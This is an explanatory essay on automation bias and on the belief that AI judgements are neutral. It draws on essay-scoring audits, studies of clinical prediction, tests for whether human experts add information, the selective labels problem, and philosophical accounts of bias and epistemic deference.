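# Automation Bias and the Assumption That AI Is Neutral: When Disagreeing With a Model Is Taken for Human Bias

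## How disagreement with a model comes to be called human bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers have documented it among pilots, radiologists and soldiers. The same tendency can affect how people judge one another. When an examiner, a doctor or a judge disagrees with a model, an onlooker may take the model's answer as neutral and attribute the whole difference to that person's prejudice or mood. The onlooker is sometimes right, because people do overrule good algorithms for bad reasons, but sometimes the person has caught an error that the model could not detect.

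University admissions offer a concrete setting. Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, and two people scored each applicant's short essays. For the next cycle, Virginia Tech (2025) replaced one of the two people with a language model. If the human and the model differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Suppose that a reader gives an essay 10 and the model gives it 7. The reader's manager (an invented figure; nothing in Virginia Tech's procedure calls for this) looks at the two numbers and concludes that the reader is biased in the applicant's favour. Written out, the reasoning runs:

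1. The model is impartial.
2. The reader's score departs from the model's.
3. So the departure is the reader's bias.

People usually believe a model is impartial because it is consistent. "The AI does not get tired. It doesn't get grumpy," Virginia Tech's head of enrolment told the Associated Press reporter Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. That is true, but a model can make the same error consistently. Often the belief is unstated. Carú (2026), in a paper for an engineering-education conference, recommended a division of labour with "AI for objective assessment" and people for feedback, wording that implies AI is objective. People who hold this belief also overlook where a model's scores come from. Developers of essay-scoring systems commonly train them on essays that people have already marked, so the system predicts the mark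 those earlier readers would have given. Such a mark is a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the thing that matters, here the quality of the essay. If the earlier readers were biased, the model will tend to reproduce their bias.

Saying that the reader "departs" from the model also assumes that the model is the baseline, meaning the judgement treated as correct or impartial, against which others are measured. The gap is three points measured from either score. Twenty years before Virginia Tech's change, the testing company ETS considered a very similar arrangement for its essay-scoring program, e-rater, but did not assume that either score was correct. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes how a large gap would send the essay to a second reader, who would check whether fatigue had affected the first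 reader or whether something in the essay had caused the program to misscore it.

Concluding that the gap is bias requires three further conditions. The reader must differ from the model in the same direction on other essays, since one high mark could be an accident. The reader must also have no private information, meaning facts the model lacks. Finally, the reader and the model must have been scoring the same quality.

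Whether a human reader appears biased can depend on which model is used as the baseline. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports an audit in which twelve language models from four providers each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' average severity differed by up to 219 points, so a reader in the middle of the range would look lenient beside the harshest model and severe beside the mildest. Their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, and an organisation that compared them on that statistic would have thought them nearly interchangeable. Severity also shifted between the older and newer versions in all five pairs compared, by as much as 133 points. A reader could therefore start to look biased after an upgrade without marking any differently. Many of the models were cheap or ageing, and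 stronger ones may differ less.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

An override is a human decision that departs from an algorithm's recommendation. People can err by overriding too rarely or too often, and researchers have a separate name for each error.

Automation bias leads people to override automated systems too rarely, which produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a pilot follows an electronic checklist and shuts down one engine although the cockpit instruments show that the fire is in the other. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude, no alarm sounds, and the pilot overlooks the altimeter. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives both examples and stresses that an error counts as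 automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when every instrument agrees with it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the system anyway. In the essay case, the manager can read the essay on file. If it is as good as the reader thought, a manager who never opens it shows the weak form, and one who reads it, sees its quality and still sides with the model shows the strong form. If the essay deserves a 7, the manager has shown neither.

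Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The accuracy condition is easy to forget in casual use. A reader who keeps a score of 10 when a model gives a different score is averse in this sense only if the model is the better marker, which cannot be determined from the two scores alone. A charge of algorithm aversion therefore requires a record of how the person and the algorithm have each performed, unlike a charge of automation bias, which requires evidence about what the person could have checked.

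### Statistical bias, unfair bias and noise

The word "bias" in the manager's conclusion could mean several things. Suppose for now that an essay has a correct mark of 10. A reader marks it on four occasions, having forgotten it each time, and gives 8, 12, 9 and 11. The marks average 10, so the reader has no statistical bias, which is error that leans consistently in one direction. The reader does have noise, which is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same or similar cases. A model that gives the essay 9 all four times has no noise but has a statistical bias of one point.

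A standard formula combines the two:

mean squared error = (statistical bias)² + (noise)²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The reader's total is 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, and the model's is 1 + 0 = 1, so the model is biased but more accurate. A manager would be right to trust it over this reader, but wrong to call the reader biased. A second model that gave the essay 7 every time would be just as consistent as the first, but its total would be 9, far worse than the reader's.

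Unfair bias is an unjustified difference in the treatment of people or groups. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, illustrate it with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses the die treats the other players unfairly, but there is nothing unfair about a class building an identical die because the teacher has promised everyone a better grade for rolling sixes.

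Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review of the concept, instead treats inaccuracy and unfairness as separate faults that may or may not occur together. This separation is useful for essay scoring, because a model that predicted past readers' marks perfectly would have no error against those marks but would reproduce whatever unfairness the readers had shown. An average error of zero can also hide unfairness, as it would if a model took a point from every non-native writer and added a point to an equal number of other applicants.

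Studies of real systems show that these faults can occur separately. A Cambridge-led project tested three models on 761 psychology essays from three British universities, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. When the models re-marked 100 of the essays over five days, Gemini 3 Flash repeated its own mark 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%, according to the project's report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*. Few human markers could match that consistency. Yet on average all three models marked several points lower than people did on essays with a human mark of 75 out of 100, and several points higher on essays with a human mark of 50. They also gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary, features that barely predicted the human marks. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports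 something closer to unfairness in two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families. Both consistently marked down essays in informal or non-native English, though in mathematics they still counted a casually worded correct answer as correct.

The Cambridge comparison reverses the manager's inference. It treats human marks as the "ground truth", while acknowledging that they are imperfect, so any systematic difference counts as the models' bias. But some of the models' tendency to mark closer to the middle would appear even with a perfect marker. Human marks contain noise, so some of the essays that people marked at 75 scored that high by chance, and a perfect marker would give that group an average somewhat below 75. This noise doesn't explain the models' preference for length and vocabulary as easily.

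Human marking can be very noisy. In the essay part of *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the average rank correlation between two human markers was 0.054, where 1 is perfect agreement on which essays were better and 0 is none. When marking is that noisy, a gap between one reader's score and a model's is almost no evidence of the reader's bias, and little evidence about the model. When the researchers showed the models sample essays, the models' scores moved closer to the human average, but the models became no better at telling a good essay from a poor one.

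### What a charge of bias presupposes

Philosophers disagree about what bias is, and this matters for the manager's reasoning. Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), defends a norm-based account, on which bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, presents this alongside a functional account that Johnson helped develop. On the functional account, a bias is an assumption that lets a reasoner reach one definite answer when the evidence leaves several open. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and so interprets ambiguous shading as a bump or a hollow. This assumption is usually correct, and people could hardly see depth without something like it, so calling it a bias is not a criticism.

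In Johnson's main example, Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator, who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, rejects her. A second sincerely believes in equality but somehow finds Mary less suitable. The third rejection comes from a computer program trained on records of past students who went on to successful careers, most of them men. The program holds no beliefs about women, but it still moves from "woman" to "unsuitable" through an assumption that doesn't come from Mary's own record. On Johnson's account, this makes it biased in the same sense as the two people.

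Under the functional account, no model that scores the essay can be unbiased, because any system that turns prose into a number relies on assumptions that the text does not contain. So does any reader. The manager would then have to ask instead whose assumptions suit the task better, which is a reasonable question.

On Kelly's account, a manager who calls a reader biased has to name the norm that the reader has broken. That norm might be the published rubric, or the verdict that several experienced readers would reach with plenty of time. The model's score is neither of these, though it may be good evidence of what the rubric requires, depending on how the model has performed when someone checked. So a reader can disagree with the score without breaking the norm.

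A model's consistency doesn't make its score a norm either. A critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who calls a foul on the attacker every time a defender steps into the attacker's path, although the rules make it the defender's foul. The referee does this to both teams equally, so the calls are consistent, but they are all wrong, whether or not the referee counts as biased. The reviewer objects that Kelly's account implies the referee is biased, when most people would say merely incompetent. Kelly has since answered other critics, including Johnson, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025).

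The appeal to consistency has a sound basis. Kelly observes that typical biases break a symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. A model that gives the same essay the same mark every time meets one version of that requirement, which a tired reader may fail to meet. But the requirement applies to cases that are alike in the relevant respects. Two essays with the same argument, one in polished English and one in the writer's second language, may be alike in the respect the admissions office cares about, and a perfectly repeatable model can still mark them differently.

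The same review describes a problem with accusations of bias in general. If one side of a disagreement has no independent reason to think the other is biased, the other side has just as much reason to make the same accusation. When two colleagues disagree, this usually becomes obvious because each accuses the other. A model doesn't accuse the manager of bias, so the manager may never notice that the accusation could equally be made against them.

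### The case for the algorithm as baseline

None of this shows that the manager is wrong about the reader, and decades of evidence favour trusting the algorithm. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared trained experts' forecasts of how patients, students or prisoners would turn out with forecasts from a formula or table that combined recorded facts in a fixed way. The fixed method did as well or better in nearly all the studies then available. Large meta-analyses have since supported Meehl's finding, as the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods recounts in *Robophobia*. In the best known, from 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that fixed methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies.

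This is strong evidence, but the manager cannot simply apply it to essay marking. In Meehl's comparisons, later outcomes that neither side controlled, such as a relapse or a failed course, showed who had been right. An essay mark usually has no such outcome to check it against.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein also argued in *Noise* (2021) that organisations worry about bias but overlook scatter, which often does as much damage. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same case, so even a crude rule can beat a skilled but variable person. ETS's early results fit this argument. E-rater worked from about ten features, such as grammatical errors and range of vocabulary. Monaghan and Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who had twice taken the writing section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and used marks from one sitting to predict the final score from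 the other. The prediction fell within half a point 72.9% of the time with one human reader per essay, 76.6% with two, and 77.7% with one reader plus e-rater. The final scores being predicted came entirely from human readers, so adding a simple program to one reader's marks had improved the prediction of human judgement.

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) tested models on English essays from the exams that British pupils take at about 16, and found that the models agreed with an examiner more closely than two examiners agreed with each other. The essays answered only eight questions, and some models marked more harshly than others. Still, if a model's marks are closer to the typical examiner's than a second examiner's are, an examiner whose marks differ widely from the model's probably differs widely from other examiners too. That is a reasonable basis for reviewing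 the examiner's marking, but it depends on the likely disagreement with other examiners, not on the model being impartial.

Woods answers the charge that algorithms are biased by arguing that people are biased against them, judging machines unfairly harshly and preferring a worse human to a better algorithm. In several studies, patients chose a human provider even after hearing that the human was less effective. Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme in the state after one death, but made no special response to the 1,010 deaths caused by drivers on its roads in 2018. Woods would judge any algorithm by whether it outperforms the method it would replace, and would not reject it for flaws alone.

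That test is fair, though not all of Woods's evidence meets it. Woods compares a national figure of one crash per 492,000 miles with Tesla's own figure of one per 3.34 million miles when its semi-autonomous features are on. But a human driver was supervising the Teslas, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of road or count crashes the same way. The argument also concerns which decision-maker to use across thousands of cases, and an algorithm can be the better choice overall and still be wrong about the essay on the manager's desk. Woods accepts that people sometimes rely on machines too much.

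The last argument is that an algorithm's bias is easier to find and fix than a person's. David Moschella makes it in *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, an essay for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Moschella accepts that systems trained on skewed data will be skewed, but argues that developers can test a system by isolating race, gender or location and then improve the data. Moschella also thinks businesses and governments have strong incentives to do so. The point about testing is a good one, because a tester can give a model the same application essay a thousand times with only the applicant's name changed, while any human reader would notice.

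Correcting a model is less simple, because, as Emory and Grossman warn, the size of any adjustment to offset a disparity reflects the developers' own assumptions and may introduce new biases. The evidence is more encouraging when a model simply marks too harshly. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 "anchor" essays, already marked by people, were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the false-fail rate at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. Disagreements over particular essays remained, and each new version of a model would need checking again. An organisation that corrects its model this way uses its readers' pooled judgement as the standard, so a manager who had already dismissed those readers as biased would need a different standard.

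## What a disagreement can and cannot show

A gap between a person's judgement and a model's can have at least six causes, and the size of the gap does not reveal which of them is at work. Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let Y be the outcome that both are trying to judge, such as whether a student will fail a course. Let X be the recorded features, which both the person and the model have, and let V be the private information, which only the person has. Then

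Y = f(X, V) + chance

where f is whatever rule really connects the facts to the outcome. A model trained on X alone can at best learn the average outcome among cases with the same X. The person's judgement depends on both X and V, but perhaps through a much worse rule than f, and with some noise added.

| Cause of the gap | How it might arise with an essay | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
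| Human error | The reader overrates essays about sport | The reader is too generous to other essays about sport |
| Noise | The reader was tired | The same reader gives a different mark a week later |
| A different goal | The reader rewards originality, which the rubric ignores | The reader's own explanation |
| Private information | The reader knows that the events in the essay really happened | The fact itself, or a record of similar departures that proved right |
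| Model error | The model marks down non-native English | The score changes when only the wording does |
| A wrong proxy outcome | The model predicts past readers' marks well, but those readers rewarded length | A better measure of quality |

A manager who attributes the gap to human bias has chosen the explanation in the first row without checking the other five. Several causes may also operate at once. If the person has a different goal, or the model has learned a proxy outcome, the person and the model are not estimating the same Y, and nobody can say which is more accurate until someone decides what Y should be.

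### Two advisers with the same overrides

Suppose a model gives each of 100 students with identical records a 30% risk of failing a course. The model is calibrated, meaning that its risk estimates match observed frequencies, so 30 of the 100 will fail. But 20 of them have taken full-time night jobs, which no database records. Their risk is 80%, so 16 will fail. The other 80 have a risk of 17.5%, so 14 will fail. The model's estimate is correct for the group as a whole, but too low for every student with a night job and too high for everyone else.

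In an invented example, two advisers, Ana and Ben, each flag the students they expect to fail from a group of 100. Ana has talked to the students and flags the 20 with night jobs. Ben relies on hunches and in effect flags 20 at random. A model flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. Nobody acts on the flags, so every student's result is eventually known.

| | Students flagged | False alarms | Missed failures | Total errors |
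|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Ana | 20 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Ben (on average) | 20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Ana's overrides remove 12 of the model's errors and Ben's add eight. Suppose an auditor has the students' records and the advisers' flags, but doesn't have the exam results or know about the night jobs. Each adviser departed from the model on 20 of 100 students with the same X, always in the same direction. The auditor cannot tell Ana from Ben, so any rule that would classify Ben as biased on this evidence would also classify Ana as biased. The exam results would distinguish them, because 16 of Ana's 20 students fail and only about six of Ben's do.

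Ana can also look prejudiced. Suppose half the students come from poorer families and hold 15 of the 20 night jobs. Ana then flags 15 of 50 poorer students and five of 50 richer ones, so she is three times as likely to flag a poorer student as a richer one with the same record and score. An adviser who distrusted poorer students, and flagged 15 of them and five richer ones without knowing who had a night job, would produce the same figures but make about 37 errors.

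An auditor who obtained exam results by group would find that about 36% of the poorer students and 24% of the richer ones failed, so the model's 30% was too low for the poorer students and too high for the richer ones. This suggests that X lacks something, but it does not clear Ana of prejudice, since the prejudiced adviser could cite the same figures. Ana differs from that adviser because she flagged the right students within each group. Her accuracy may not settle whether the flags were fair, because a university might decide that a student's need to work should never count against them.

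The 50% threshold also reflects a goal, since it gives equal weight to a missed failure and a false alarm. If a missed failure were four times as bad as a false alarm, the sensible threshold would be 20%, and the model's scores would justify flagging all 100 students. An adviser who flagged everyone would look alarmist beside a model set at 50%, even if the adviser's risk estimate for every student matched the model's.

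### Testing whether a person adds information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned the difference between an Ana and a Ben into a statistical test, which they call ExpertTest. It starts from the hypothesis that the person's judgement carries no information about Y beyond what X already provides, and looks for evidence against it. The steps are these:

1. Pair up cases whose X is identical, or as close as possible.
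2. Count the person's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the person's two judgements and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again, then repeat the coin-tossing many times.
5. Work out how often a shuffled version has as few errors as the real one, or fewer.

If the person has nothing to go on except X, swapping the judgements of two cases with the same X should make no difference, and the real data should look like any of the shuffled versions. If the real judgements do better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the person was probably using something outside X.

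When judgements and outcomes are both yes-or-no, a pair of cases affects the result only if the person flagged exactly one of them and exactly one had the outcome. The person got the pair right if the flagged case was the one with the outcome, and wrong otherwise. Ana would get about 19 such pairs right for every one wrong, while Ben would get as many wrong as right.

The researchers ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. X was the nine items of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score based on blood tests, pulse, blood pressure and similar facts. The physician's judgement was the decision to admit the patient or send them home. The outcome Y was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

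Among 1,000 pairs of patients identical on all nine items, the physicians ordered 42 pairs correctly and two incorrectly. Among 1,808 pairs, the most the data allowed, they ordered 66 correctly and four incorrectly, although 265 of those pairs did not match exactly. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions did as well in either case. The physicians evidently had information that the score lacked. That information may have included whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include them, and a hospital's records may not mention them.

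Yet the physicians made the correct decision less often than the score would have. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of the bad outcomes, and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, and using a cut-off of 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the cut-off of 7 would have meant sending home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, whereas the physicians sent home about 1% of them. Much of the physicians' apparent inaccuracy came from preferring an unnecessary admission to a dangerous discharge.

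A person can predict worse than an algorithm and still have information it lacks, even when both share a goal. In a simulation by Alur and colleagues, the outcome is X plus V plus chance, with X ranging from −2 to 2 and V from −1 to 1. The algorithm has the exact value of X and predicts that. The expert sees only whether X and V are positive or negative, and adds noise of their own. The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Even the most favourable rescaling of the expert's forecasts reduces their error only to 1.92. ExpertTest still detected the expert's use of V in 94% of runs. Replacing this expert with the algorithm would improve the forecasts but lose the only source of information about V. The best use of such an expert is to collect what they know about V and add it to the algorithm's estimate.

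The test assumes, among other things, that the cases in each pair are so similar that a person without private information would treat them alike. When the researchers forced 500 simulated cases with three continuous features into 250 pairs, many of the matches were poor, and the test reported expertise every time although there was none. With small samples, the test can miss real expertise. With 200 simulated cases, it reliably detected only experts who ordered about three in four pairs correctly.

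The person's decision must also not affect the outcome, which is a harder condition to meet in a hospital. A specialist can easily see a patient on the ward and may decide to intervene, while a patient at home has to come back before anyone records a bad outcome. Admission might therefore raise the recorded rate of bad outcomes even if physicians had admitted people at random. The researchers point out that the specialist who decides on treatment is usually not the physician who decided on admission, and that they could observe returns to the same hospital system. These facts reduce the problem without removing it, though the effect would have to be large to explain 66 pairs against four.

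A positive result also describes the physicians as a group. It does not show that any one of them was right to overrule the score for a particular patient, or what they knew that the score left out.

### Cases that a model cannot tell apart

Identical pairs become hard to find as X includes more information. Even with nine items, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, counted 669 different profiles among 2,893 of the bleeding patients, and most profiles were shared by only a handful of people. With application essays, where X is the whole text, there would be no identical pairs.

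The researchers' later framework therefore looks for cases that no model in some chosen class can usefully tell apart. A set of cases S is "α-indistinguishable" for a class of models F if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every model f in F

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that, within S, the covariance between any model's predictions and the outcome is no more than a small amount α. An analyst divides all the cases into such sets and checks whether the person's judgement follows the outcome inside any of them. If it does, the person adds something that none of the models provides. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove that the analyst can then beat every model in the class by fitting a straight line from the person's judgements to the outcomes within each set. This lowers the mean squared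 error by at least 4c² − 2α, where c is the covariance between the person's judgement and the outcome in that set.

One study compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition at spotting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But the radiologists did better on the 148 images where all eight algorithms reported a collapse. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in that set who had no collapse, but missed 16% of those who had one.

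The radiologists in this study had only the X-rays, so V was empty. They were using information in X that eight models had missed, and a better model might learn to find it. Also, the correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of the advantage may consist of habits that radiologists share.

For the bleeding patients, the framework produced seven sets within which no simple decision tree could separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Physicians' decisions still correlated with patients' outcomes within these sets. But using the physicians' judgement to adjust the predictions for all patients lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could have been due to chance. So a person may have information the model lacks, even if using it improves predictions little on average.

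Physicians' judgement may still matter in some cases. Under one policy the researchers considered, physicians decide only the cases where their judgement added most, and a fixed rule settles the other 86%. The share of patients admitted falls from 77.0% to 53.6% among those with no bad outcome, and from 99.7% to 97.4% among those with one. Clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of the second group, so a hospital probably could not adopt this policy, but the analysis shows where overrides are most useful.

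### The value of context

A common defence of human judgement is that a person can ask about whatever makes a case unusual. In the standard example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week, and anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg will predict better. In *The Value of Context*, the economists Iakovlev and Liang (2024) analyse how much this advantage is worth.

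One model describes each person by a long list of yes-or-no facts. An algorithm reads a large share of the list, the same items for everybody. A human evaluator learns a much smaller share through a conversation, which can cover different facts for each person. The model assumes that the conversation always reveals the facts that help that person most, which favours the human evaluator. Even so, the expected benefit of choosing the facts shrinks towards zero as the list grows, so people who want an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm when the list is long enough. If the human learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, 14 facts are enough for this result, given a mild condition on what people want.

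This is because learning a few facts leaves many combinations of the others open. The evaluator's estimate averages over all those combinations, and a longer list adds so many that the estimate hardly moves, whichever few facts the evaluator learns. A longer list also gives more ways to choose which facts to reveal, but this effect is too weak to compensate. Risk-averse people who care more about a favourable evaluation than an accurate one should prefer the human evaluator, whose estimates vary less from person to person.

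The result assumes that nobody knows in advance which unusual facts matter, or in which direction. A broken leg does not fit that assumption, because everyone knows it makes a trip to the cinema less likely. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient having a thyroid examination who lived near Chernobyl during the nuclear accident. Context can remain valuable when a fact has a known effect like this, or when so few facts matter that one conversation can cover them. The model also leaves out information that only a human could obtain, the V in the earlier examples.

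The argument counts against a general belief that meeting people reveals who they are. It counts much less against an override based on a fact the person can name, such as a night job. An organisation that asks people to write down the fact behind each override can at least tell the two apart.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Telling Ana from Ben required exam results for all 100 students. Often, though, the decision itself prevents some outcomes from being observed, so they are recorded only for cases decided one way. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the usual example. A judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether the defendant returns for trial.

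Suppose that Ana's flags had meant refusing students a place on the course. Of the 80 students she admits, 14 fail, and the 20 she refuses have no results. If k of those 20 would have failed, Ana has made 14 + (20 − k) errors, and a model that admitted everyone would have made 14 + k. Ana does better than the model if k is above 10. In the example k is 16, but the university cannot know this, since its results are consistent with any k from 0 to 20. For Ben k is about 6, so he does worse than the model, but the university cannot know that either.

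The records can also count against the more skilled adviser. If the university trains a new model on the students whom Ana admitted, the model will predict a 17.5% failure rate for students with this record. Her refusals will then look even harder to justify than they did against a score of 30%, because she kept out the students most likely to fail. If the university acts on the new score and admits all 100, 30 will fail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations of the algorithm.

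Statisticians can respond by reporting a range, an approach called partial identification. In Ana's case, they could say that between 14 and 34 of the 100 students would have failed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers who have information outside the record. It gets a single answer only by assuming that, among cases with the same X, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. That amounts to assuming that the decision-maker has no useful private information, which is the hypothesis that ExpertTest checks. An evaluation that relies on this assumption therefore excludes from the start the possibility that Ana has such information.

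Comparing people with a model on recorded outcomes also requires assuming that people sometimes accept and sometimes refuse every kind of case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable. If people always refuse some cases because they seem clear, a model has no outcomes to learn from for those cases. The comparison therefore leaves out the obvious cases, where human judgement may be at its best. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this problem with child-protection hotlines in mind, where an outcome is recorded only if a worker decides to look into a call. Methods that learned from outcomes became less accurate, while a model that learned only to imitate the workers' decisions was unaffected, because those decisions are all on record.

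Outside evidence can help. If the university had once admitted everyone with this record and seen 30% fail, a failure rate of 17.5% among Ana's students would show that she was choosing well. Ben's students would still fail at 30%. Economists who study bail use a related idea that relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others.

### How far a person should defer

Both advisers may feel equally sure. Someone in their position has to decide how much weight to give a model that disagrees, and philosophers have offered two main approaches.

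One approach treats the person and the model as peers. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become less confident, since neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. Grote and Berens (2020) brought this problem into medicine in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*. They define peers as parties who are equally competent in a particular activity. As quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*, they ask how much weight a clinician should give to an algorithm's conflicting diagnosis.

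*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes averaging the clinician's probabilities with the algorithm's as one way to settle such a conflict. If an adviser puts a student's risk at 80% and the model puts it at 30%, the average is 55%. A manager who has no record of the adviser, and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be like Ana or like Ben, should also estimate 55%. But that estimate is wrong in either case, because the true risk is 80% for the students Ana flags and 30% for those Ben flags. Averaging suits people who have the same evidence and are equally good at using it. Ana and the model don't meet those conditions because she has all of its evidence and more, and Ben and the model don't meet them for a different reason.

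Grote and Berens lean towards trusting the program in a case where it and a dermatologist disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. The program has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, so they suggest that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", although they think it hard to judge without knowing how the program reached its answer. The argument is partly right, since a doctor outvoted by a panel should usually hesitate. However, these experts never met the patient, and any mistake they share will also be in the program.

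The other approach treats the model as a superior authority. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes Bjerring and Busch, who argue that a practitioner who knows of a more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable source should "treat it as an expert and align her verdicts" with it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines a strong version of this view, preemptionism, on which the authority's answer replaces a person's own reasons altogether. Its main support is the track-record argument that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make the result worse.

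That is good advice for Ben, who would make 30 errors instead of 38 by copying the model, but Ana would make 30 instead of 18. The track-record argument might not apply to Ana, since she has the better record, but the emergency physicians were less accurate than the score by a simple count and still knew things that the score left out. The argument compares overall accuracy, as though the more accurate source were better on every kind of case. The relevant record for an override is how often the person has been right when they disagreed with the model.

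Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because an authority may not have considered everything a non-expert knows. People may also assume that an AI system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. On Lange's alternative, a person should normally defer to a system of proven reliability, but should reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
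- There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same error.
- Another authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A preemptionist will object to the last of these, private information, because Ben also believes that he has noticed something the model missed. If people may decide for themselves when an exception applies, the exceptions will reintroduce their errors. In 1989 Meehl and two colleagues warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many cases that seem to call for it. Lange's rule tells Ana when she may reconsider, but Ben needs results to discover that he is mistaken.

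As a partial remedy, Lange suggests giving the system the new information and asking again. This works best with a model that accepts ordinary language. If an adviser tells it about the night job and the estimate rises to 80%, the disagreement disappears. If the estimate does not change, the adviser learns that the model discounts the fact, but not whether that is correct.

Another proposal, from Kempt and Nagel, is to bring in a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the AI system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call this the second-opinion approach. Virginia Tech's rule for large gaps between essay scores works much the same way. A second person can catch carelessness or noise in either score. But someone who has read only the file, without speaking to the student or examining the patient, lacks V just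 as the model does, and may side with the model for that reason alone.

Pozzi and colleagues also question whether one side of every disagreement must be wrong. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment, having heard that the patient had a bad experience with these drugs and fears another bleed. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open. Dr Parker has information that the AI system lacks, but the two recommendations may also reflect different views of how much bleeding risk to accept to treat a small clot. More data on similar patients would improve the estimates of each risk, but would not determine which risk this patient should take.

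## Experiments on whether people think algorithms are less biased

When reasoning about the essay, the manager assumes the model is impartial, and many people seem to share that belief. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey. Among respondents who saw racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and performance reviews as a problem, 54% expected AI to make things fairer and 13% expected it to make things worse.

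Survey answers like these mix opinions about AI with opinions about employers. To isolate opinions about AI, psychologists describe the same decision to everyone, but tell some participants that a person made it and others that an algorithm did. They assign the versions at random, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the label.

### Unequal outcomes from a person or an algorithm

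In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to call a gender or racial disparity biased when it resulted from decisions made by an algorithm rather than a person. This was also true of members of stigmatised groups. Bonezzi and Ostinelli suggest that people expect an algorithm to apply its rules regardless of whom it is judging, and therefore to treat everyone equally.

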